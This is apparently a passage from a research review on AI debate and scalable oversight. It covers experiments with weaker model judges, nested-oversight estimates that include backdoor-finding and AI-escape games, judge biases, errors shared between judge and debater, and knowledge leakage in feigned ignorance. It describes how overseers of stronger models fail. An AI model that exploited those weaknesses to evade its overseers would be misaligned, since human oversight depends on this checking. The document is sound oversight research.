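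A word limit on a model only roughly imitates a time limit on a person. A person with five minutes reads part of the material and reasons normally about that part, whereas a model with a fifty-word limit reads everything but cannot write out its reasoning. The limit therefore creates a reasoning gap as much as a time gap, though for some models it may create neither. When Kenton and colleagues asked their judges to write out their reasoning before answering, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The researchers suspected that weaker judges were relying on their own reasoning and ignoring better reasoning from the debaters.

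An experimenter can also withhold a tool from the judge. For example, Alice might be able to run the library's program while the judge has to trace it by hand. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some debaters a calculator but did not give one to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 grade-school math problems, each with a right and a wrong answer.

Their measure was the agent score difference, which is how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer when the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer when the AI argues for that. In the version they report,

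agent score difference = 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false))

so the maximum is 2, and 0 means that lying pays as well as honesty. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge, in other words, believed a truthful consultant only 14 to 18 percentage points more than a lying one. For comparison, an AI that had to say what the unaided judge already thought would have scored 1.24.

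That last figure means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% before hearing anyone, which leaves a narrow gap. Debate raised it to between 84% and 86%. The missing calculator probably had little to do with either result. A debater with a calculator would be unlikely to get a sum wrong, so the researchers asked for conceptual mistakes to keep the wrong answers plausible. A calculator does little to settle a dispute over a mistake such as misreading which of two quantities is larger. The averages also combine debaters with and without the tool. The experiment is better evidence against consultancy than about the effect of withholding tools.

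### Nine tasks and four judges

The broadest test of whether the kind of gap between judge and experts matters is still the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. It used 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and consultant. In three tasks, the experts had a text that the judge could not see: a science-fiction story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a graduate-level science question. Five tasks had no hidden text: general exam questions, the popular falsehoods of TruthfulQA, logic problems, school mathematics, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth task used college-level questions with pictures, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge.

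Each debate lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. For every turn, the debater produced four versions and the same model picked the most persuasive. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its results against the judge's own unaided answers were less consistent:

| Judge | Debate compared with unaided, text hidden | Debate compared with unaided, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma7B | No better | Worse |
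| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The difference on the picture questions was not significant (p = 0.11). On the questions with a hidden text, all four judges did best when they were given the text, so the debates conveyed only part of what it contained.

The study doesn't establish whether debate helped on some tasks because the judge lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability, or because the gap between judge and experts was larger. A judge who can't see a story has little to go on and much to gain, while a judge of school mathematics can often work out the answer alone. The science questions were asked both with and without hidden text, which should help separate these explanations, but in the hidden-text version the debaters had an expert's explanation of the correct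 answer. That made the experts stronger as well as making the judge relatively more ignorant.

The trend also depended on the kind of task. Kenton and colleagues ranked five debaters by how often each persuaded the judge. When the text was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On tasks without a hidden text, debaters differed much less in both how persuasive they were and how accurate the judge was. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on debaters who hold information the judges can't get themselves. If so, an encouraging trend in debates about hidden texts is weak evidence that supervision will keep up in mathematics or programming. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference on any type of task.

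The study also compared open consultancy, where the AI argues for the answer it chooses, with open debate, where one debater defends the answer it chooses and the other has to oppose it. Judges did a little better with open consultancy when the chosen answer was right, but much better with open debate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Open consultancy scored higher on hidden-text tasks and about the same on the others, mainly because the AI usually chose the correct answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the extreme case, a judge who always believes the AI's preferred answer. On a sample of their mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score over 90% without supervising anything. For training, noticing the remaining errors matters more than overall accuracy, because rewarding them would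 teach the model to repeat them.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, with several caveats. They did not train any debaters, although debate is mainly meant as a training method. Their models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers. They also suspected that the judges' training had prepared them much better for answering questions than for judging debates, which would raise their unaided scores relative to their scores with debate. They had no human judges, and no AI that was superhuman at most of the tasks they tested.

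### The judge that theory assumes

In the mathematical theory of debate, the judge has limited computing time. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a procedure *H* that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, *H* can only answer questions that are easy to compute. It can handle harder questions if an AI offers an answer *x* for it to check. With two debaters, Alice wins if there is some *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

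Later work studies how little human judgement a protocol needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that a constant amount can be enough to verify a long computation, if a person could in principle have checked the full record. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both model human judgement as an oracle, which a protocol can consult for answers but should consult rarely.

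In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that the judge has to read. In the library dispute, suppose Bob falsely claims that the program charges one day's fine for a book that is one day late. He has to write down every intermediate value in the calculation, so at least one step must be wrong, and Alice names a wrong one. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, this takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

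A verified quotation is partly similar to this, because a debater points to a place in the text and the judge can trust what is there. One can also argue that a text too long to read is effectively hidden. But the judge in the theory can look up any part of the question or the debate, and can always decide the disputed step correctly from what it finds. A judge with a quotation from a hidden story can't read the surrounding text, and may misread the line without that context.

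The theory assumes something close to a time gap, with a judge who reasons perfectly about whatever they read. Experiments have mostly created knowledge gaps instead, or used as judges weaker models that reason badly. Among experiments with human judges, the two by Parrish and colleagues come closest to the theory. Their judges had the story but little time to read it, and debate did not help. But these experiments were hardly a fair test of the theory, because each side gave only one or two short speeches, so the debaters could not narrow their dispute to a step the judge could check.

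## How well does a weaker model stand in for an uninformed person?

Researchers usually get a judge that needs help by choosing a smaller or older model than the debaters. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 might judge a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.6. This requires no hidden document or special training, and the experimenter can confirm that the judge is weaker by having each model answer the questions on its own.

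A small model acting as judge is weak in a different way from a history professor judging a debate about Python. The professor can still notice a dodged question or distrust a claim she can't check. The small model may well be better at Python than she is, but it is worse than the large model at nearly everything, including following an argument. Debate might therefore help the professor even if it doesn't help the small model.

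The best defence of using a weaker model as the judge is that it imitates a real plan, in which last year's model helps to supervise this year's. The overseer in that plan is a weaker model, so the experimenter doesn't have to show that the judge resembles a person. But the results then apply to that plan and are only weak evidence of how people would do.

### Last year's model overseeing this year's

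*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed only 81% of the time. But smaller steps are easier, so taking more of them can improve the overall chance of success.

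Engels and colleagues used four games, in which an overseer plays against a model that tries to defeat it, to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9% of the points. The researchers worked out how skill at each game rose with general ability, separately for the overseer and its opponent, and then calculated how often oversight would succeed for a given gap in general ability between the two.

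With a gap of 400 points, the estimate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about spotting a hidden enemy), 10.0% for finding a backdoor in a program, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. Random players almost never win the other games. All four estimates fell as the overseen system grew stronger, with debate's levelling off at about 50%.

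In the debates, which used questions from TruthfulQA, stronger judges did better, but the debaters' strength made little difference. Engels and colleagues find this promising, since it suggests that a good overseer can withstand very persuasive debaters. But supporters of debate hope that stronger debaters will make the judge more accurate, and here they didn't. The success rates are extrapolated from fitted lines, on the assumption that errors at one step don't affect the next.

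Under this plan, we still need to know how well people judge, because a person has to decide whether the first model in the chain can be trusted.

### An early success with trained judges

Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave weaker judges little or no help when no text was hidden from them. Later in 2024, the post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reported a better result after training the judges. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, with the choices cut to the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The experimenters trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on 500 debates labeled with the correct answers. For comparison, they trained "blind" judges on the same questions and answers without the debates.

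On 1,000 new questions, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 69.2% to 73.2%, and to 75.2% when each debater picked the best of four drafts. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 79.3%, and to 79.8% with the best of four drafts. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind judge, whichever model was debating. The gain disappeared when judges trained on debates by debaters of mixed ability, presumably because they learned to ignore the debates.

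The small models could use the debate arguments only after they had been taught how with 500 worked examples, which a competent adult would be unlikely to need. The experiment therefore supports the objection to weak judges as much as it supports debate.

### Five pairs of models

By 2026, some weaker models could use a debate without such training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

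One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree. The weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended the same kind of solution without a critic. The stronger model never had to argue for an answer it judged wrong.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because most of the solutions were correct. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all of them is still right 70% of the time. F1 is a score for how well a judge identifies one class of cases:

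F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two such scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 on the correct solutions and 0 on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones has a macro-F1 of 0.76. This judge's accuracy is 80%, only ten points above the first judge's 70%, so a gain in macro-F1 can be much larger than the corresponding gain in accuracy.

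| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
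| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The gains in the first three rows also appear in the judges' error rates, which fell from 20% to 12%, from 19% to 8% and from 30% to 19%, so they are not just an effect of the measure. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one. The experiment would probably have detected a gain of more than three to five points in the last two rows.

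The Opus pairing comes closest to the plan of having one generation oversee the next, since the judge is the previous version of the debater. It also had the largest gain. But the puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so Opus 4.5 lacked reasoning ability rather than knowledge.

### When the critic helped

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues tested the first condition by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the solution. The scores were almost equal in the two pairings that gained nothing from debate. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this alone was not enough for debate to help.

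One programming problem shows how a judge handled an objection. The problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which certain sizes had to add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that were too small to be possible. Without the critic's objection, Qwen3.5-35B traced the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the true minimum was higher, the judge made up a new three-point example, traced the program on it, and found the fault.

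The gpt-oss judge did much worse with an equally good objection. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and fill in a questionnaire to measure how common each kind of behaviour was. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that gained from debate had done some checking of their own in 88% to 100% of consultancies and 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Adding a critic seems to have made these two judges less careful, as if they were leaving the checking to the critic. No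 human reviewed a sample of Claude's ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a small measurement error could not explain the drop for gpt-oss.

A competent adult would presumably meet the second condition more often than gpt-oss-20B did. It is less clear that she could check a claim about code at all, and the judges in the NYU pilots often couldn't find anything useful to look up. So it is unclear which group of model judges imitates her better.

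The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than their checking suggests. Their macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, as would happen if they had copied it. Copying works here because the critic was free to agree and was not told to mislead. If the critic had been assigned a wrong answer to defend, copying would have been a serious weakness.

### How much depends on the judge

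Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Those pairings also used some of the least capable models, so general ability is another possible explanation.

The size of the gain depended on the judge. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, so that the judge was as strong as the debaters, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score after debates hardly changed, but its score after consultancies rose because the stronger judge could spot more of the wrong solutions without a critic.

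The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own code and to work through an example before deciding. With a simpler prompt that left this out, Qwen3.5-35B did better after consultancies, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. The researchers treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for that pairing. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, partly because it began to produce verdicts that the software couldn't read. Experimenters therefore can't use one weak model with one prompt to estimate how much debate would help people.

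Two other results were more stable. A second independent consultant didn't help the Qwen judges, so debate's advantage on code didn't come only from more computation. The critic's opening message accounted for the whole gain. In the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether or not the judge read the rebuttals that followed. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' finding about extra rounds.

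### The same authors' null result

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results from a similar experiment. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B, on programming tasks and an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed solutions, with no speeches, worked about as well as any other method, or better.

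Debate did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. In one programming condition, where two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own solution, the judge gave the correct verdict in 11% of these cases, compared with 62% in consultancy. The judge could reject both solutions but seldom did. Elasky and Nakasako described such judges as too credulous. They thought the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that at least one must be right.

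The later paper gives a different explanation for the judge's tendency to approve wrong programs. Many of the programming tasks had ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, so a program could follow the instructions and still count as wrong. A judge who approved it would be marked down unfairly. The researchers reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original collection and found such problems in 57%. They had already corrected some of these problems before the first experiment.

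Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation, because debate also did worse than consultancy on the puzzles in some conditions, such as 72.6% against 78.0% with a single GPT-5-mini proposer. The later experiment changed the models, the tasks and parts of the protocol, so we can't tell which change produced the positive result. Stronger judges are a plausible cause, and if they were the cause, experiments with small judges have probably made debate look worse than it is.

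### Order and length

A judge should reach the same verdict whichever debater speaks first, but model judges often don't. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) gave eight model judges 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard to compare, then swapped the order of the answers in each pair. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases, while judges from the stronger MiniMax series changed theirs in 12% to 15%. The researchers also padded answers with harmless filler to test for a preference for length. The rate of bias on that test was 55% for the smallest judge and about 13% for the MiniMax models.

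These biases are strongest in the models that experimenters are most likely to choose as non-experts. Across the eight judges, the less accurate models tended to change their verdicts more often, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts. An experimenter who picks a weaker model to create a gap in ability is therefore likely to get a more biased judge.

Longer arguments can make model judges more sensitive to the order in which the sides are presented. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged legal cases argued by other models. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

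The usual remedy for position bias is to run every debate in both orders and average the results, as the 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 did. This stops either side from gaining an advantage from its position, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges were right on 60% to 69% of pairs where the order made no difference, and on 47% to 51% of pairs where it did, which is about what guessing between two options would give. Averaging turns those cases into half-marks, which pulls the scores for debate and consultancy closer together. Better prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that models given plain instructions ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones, and that worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced both this effect and the effect of position.

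People have weaknesses similar to those of models. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may be partly due to the stories, because there were only four and each always had the same speaking order, so the two groups of judges also read about different crimes.

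The main result is firmer. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy, and this moved people's verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, though it wasn't statistically significant by itself. They had kept only the rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so tricks that work on models seem to work on people to some extent. Because of this selection, the study can't show whether people are more or less susceptible than models, which an experimenter would need to know to correct for the bias.

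### Errors that judge and debater share

Someone who has never heard of a chemical has no opinion about whether it is safe, but a model judge may have learned the same false claim about it as the debater defending that claim. The judge then starts the debate on the wrong side, and the honest debater has to correct a false belief rather than supply missing information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that using models to oversee other models assumes the judge remains informative when the overseen model is wrong. Shared errors break that assumption in the cases where oversight is needed.

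Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

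Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, since mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. It lowered the scores of stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong. A weaker judge makes this same error about stronger models in a debate, unless the arguments change its answer.

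It is possible to measure how alike two models are while allowing for how often both are simply right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If their observed agreement is 75%, their similarity is 0.28.

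Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. These results are correlations, and the judges weren't reading debates. The researchers also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which suggests that shared errors will become a larger problem for model judges as models improve.

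In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the proposer, critic and judge came from the same family, so the critic and judge would both miss a flaw that the whole family tends to miss. There are signs of this in the puzzles. In at least 89% of the cases where a judge approved a wrong solution, it had checked the solution against the proposer's rule without properly testing the rule. Critics that missed a flaw had usually done the same. A comparison with judges from other families would show how much of this comes from shared training and how much from the difficulty of the puzzles.

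Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible but partial precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of model judge. Asking one judge several times helps even less. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Errors across repeated Qwen3 verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones.

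## Can a strong model convincingly act as if it did not know?

A strong model can usually follow an argument better than a weak one, but it is also more likely to know the answer already. It can be instructed to judge as if it didn't, which is called feigned ignorance. This requires no special training or hidden document, but it fails if knowledge the judge should lack affects what it says or decides (leakage).

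A history professor who doesn't know Python can judge a debate about it without pretending to be a non-expert. A model imitating her has to work out which claims she could check and which she would have to take on trust, and then give the verdict she would have given.

### Ways to ask for ignorance

An experimenter can give the model a persona, which is a description of someone to imitate, such as a ten-year-old pupil. The experimenter can also list what that person does and doesn't know, for instance loops but not recursion. Another option is to tell the model to use only the transcript. Kenton and colleagues did this in their hidden-text tasks, where they told the judge that it hadn't read the article and should "choose the correct answer based on the evidence presented". The experimenter can also tell the model to answer as if its training data had ended in, say, 2018.

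A judge model whose prompt leaves out the article doesn't need to pretend it hasn't read it, unless the article was in its training data. In that case, the judge may have learned what the article says and would have to act as if it didn't know.

Knowledge in the prompt is rarely a problem for a debate experiment, because the experimenter can delete it. It is useful for studying leakage because the experimenter knows exactly what the model should ignore and can change it. The usual problem with model judges is knowledge in the weights, which is harder to study because nobody can list it or easily alter it. Evidence about one kind of knowledge doesn't settle how models handle the other, because a prompt can label a particular fact as off limits, but no such label in the weights identifies what a history professor would know.

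### A secret in the prompt

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies models that speak as game characters. The game keeps a record of who can hear and understand what, and passes the whole record to the model. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model understands Spanish, but its character doesn't. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse.

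One such reply could be a lucky guess. Zhang therefore wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. Suppose version A has a mirror in the warehouse and version B has a glove in the basement. A reply uses the target if it names the object or place from its own version, and it uses the foil if it names one from the other version. Then

net use = share of replies that use the target − share that use the foil

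A character who always suggests checking the basement uses the target in version B and the foil in version A, for a net use of 0. A character who repeats what the mechanics said uses the target every time, for a net use of 100 percentage points. If 70 of 100 replies use the target and 5 use the foil, net use is 65 points. Net use measures whether replies change when the secret changes, which guessing can't explain.

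Across 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the record marked as inaudible. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked at similar rates.

Most of the models understood the scene. When Zhang asked them separately, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes that models judged correctly. For example, one character mentioned an envelope, complained of not understanding a word, and then added that it was something about the parking lot.

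Stating explicitly that the character didn't speak the language lowered net use by 33 points on average, but six models still had net use of between 39 and 69 points. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use increased with model size, from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points at 9 billion.

Proprietary models did much better, and their results are the best evidence that a strong model can keep a secret when told to. Five of the six that Zhang tested stayed at or below 9 points in all four main conditions, and GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point. They still used facts that the character was allowed to know in about 99% of control scenes, so they were not simply saying nothing. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at up to 36 points, though in one condition raising its reasoning effort from low to high cut its net use from 26 points to 3.

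But the result could depend on seemingly irrelevant details of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, and Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. When four features of the prompt changed together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. An experimenter who finds no leakage with one prompt can't assume there will be none with another.

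### A verdict is a choice

In a further test with four open-weight models, the character had to choose between two places to search. Characters chose place A 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the hidden fact pointed to A than when it pointed to B. A character can therefore act on a secret without mentioning it.

This matters more for debate than leaks in conversation do, because a verdict is also a choice between two options. A judge could write an explanation that cites only the debaters and still pick the answer it already knew. Zhang did not run the search test on proprietary models, so although GPT-6 Sol almost never repeated a secret, the results don't show whether the secret would have influenced its choice.

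Zhang also tried several remedies. In one, the model listed what the character could perceive and then answered from the list. This cut net use by 65% on average, but only worked for models that left the secret off the list. When the secret was spoken in a language the character didn't know, GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of its lists. In another remedy, the model filtered the scene itself, but sometimes removed too much. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, so the character could no longer repeat things it should have known.

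The remedy that worked was to have ordinary software write the prompt using only what the character could observe. Average net use in the second group of scenes fell from 61 points to zero, and characters used permitted facts as often as before. But controlling the prompt can't remove what a debate judge learned in training.

### Pretending that it is still 2018

Telling a model to pretend that its knowledge ends at an earlier date tests whether an instruction can hold back knowledge in the weights. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes three sets of questions. One set asked directly about facts that had changed, such as who the US president was. Another asked for the meanings of words that had acquired a new sense, such as "TikTok". The third asked about things that a later event had affected. For example, a model pretending that it is 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics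 will take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

Three models changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5% of the direct questions and 70% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the questions about affected events. They could withhold a fact when asked for it directly, but often failed to withhold its consequences. A debate judge has to do the latter, which is harder. Someone judging a 2018 debate about Olympic planning would have to ignore both the pandemic and how knowing about it affects their impression of the arguments.

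Models trained to reason at length did better on the affected events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3.

Better prompts also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the date they were pretending it was, then briefly recall relevant facts and their years before answering. On questions about affected events, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 51% to 66%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%. The researchers suspect that reasoning led the model to recall later events.

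Failures were not rare even when Llama-3.3-70B was asked very directly whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened. The model could date all of these events correctly when free to use its knowledge. When it had to pretend that the date was in the year of the event, it correctly denied the event 67% of the time, or 91% with the better prompt.

### Clean reasoning, informed forecasts

These tests count definite answers, but a judge's knowledge might show only as greater confidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, looked for this effect in probability forecasts. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. The outcomes of 201 were known before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen them. The other 276 outcomes came too late for any model to know. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge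 from before January 1, 2023.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score,

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the models could set aside what they knew, they should have forecast both groups of questions about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of widely reported events is harder to suppress.

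The questions with later outcomes were about as hard as the others for human forecasters, whose early predictions scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two groups. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known.

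In models trained to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning written under the pretended date did not refer to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067). An experimenter therefore can't rule out leakage just because a judge's explanation uses only arguments from the transcript.

This seems to conflict with reasoning models' success on questions like the Olympics one. One possible explanation is that someone in 2018 would have had a definite answer, which a model can work out from the four-year cycle. A forecast has no such answer, so knowing the outcome can shift the model's probability without contradicting its reasoning.

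### Acting like a fifth-grader

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found a different problem with personas when they compared models' answers to reading questions with 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six. They gave the models the same texts and questions and told them to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who might not always be right. The text was in the prompt, so the models had to hide their reading skill rather than their knowledge of the text. That skill is stored in the weights, as are facts learned in training.

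The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. The six models imitating them answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly, and the newer Gemini model scored higher than the smaller, cheaper one, so greater ability made the imitation worse. Prompting for a below-average pupil was also unreliable, because one of the two models given that prompt mostly failed to follow it.

Balog and Bakken's remedy was to limit the model's memory. The model writes down a few facts from the text. The software then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. In one version, the model reads the text once and keeps four facts for all the questions. In the other, it rereads the text for each question and keeps two facts each time. The researchers took these limits from psychological studies of how much people can hold in mind, rather than adjusting them to fit the pupils' scores.

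The table shows how Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite did. The researchers split the pupils into two groups and used one group to show how closely real pupils resemble each other.

| | Distance from pupils' average score | Difference in spread of scores (0 = identical) | Agreement on which questions are hard (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pupils | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
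| Persona only | 0.285 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Four facts for all questions | 0.031 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
| Two facts per question | 0.238 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

Keeping four facts brought the model's average score almost as close to the pupils' average as that of other pupils, and greatly improved the spread. But the model still made its mistakes on different questions from the pupils, and was worse than random guessing at matching which questions they found hard. Guessing may do fairly well on this measure because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both pupils and guessers. Keeping two facts per question matched difficulty better but left the average far too high.

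Like Zhang's remedy, this one uses software to remove information instead of asking the model to ignore it. An experimenter could limit a debate judge in the same way, by having it keep four points from the transcript and then removing the transcript. This would imitate a person's limited memory, but it would not help if the judge already knew the answer.

### Knowing too much and playing dumb

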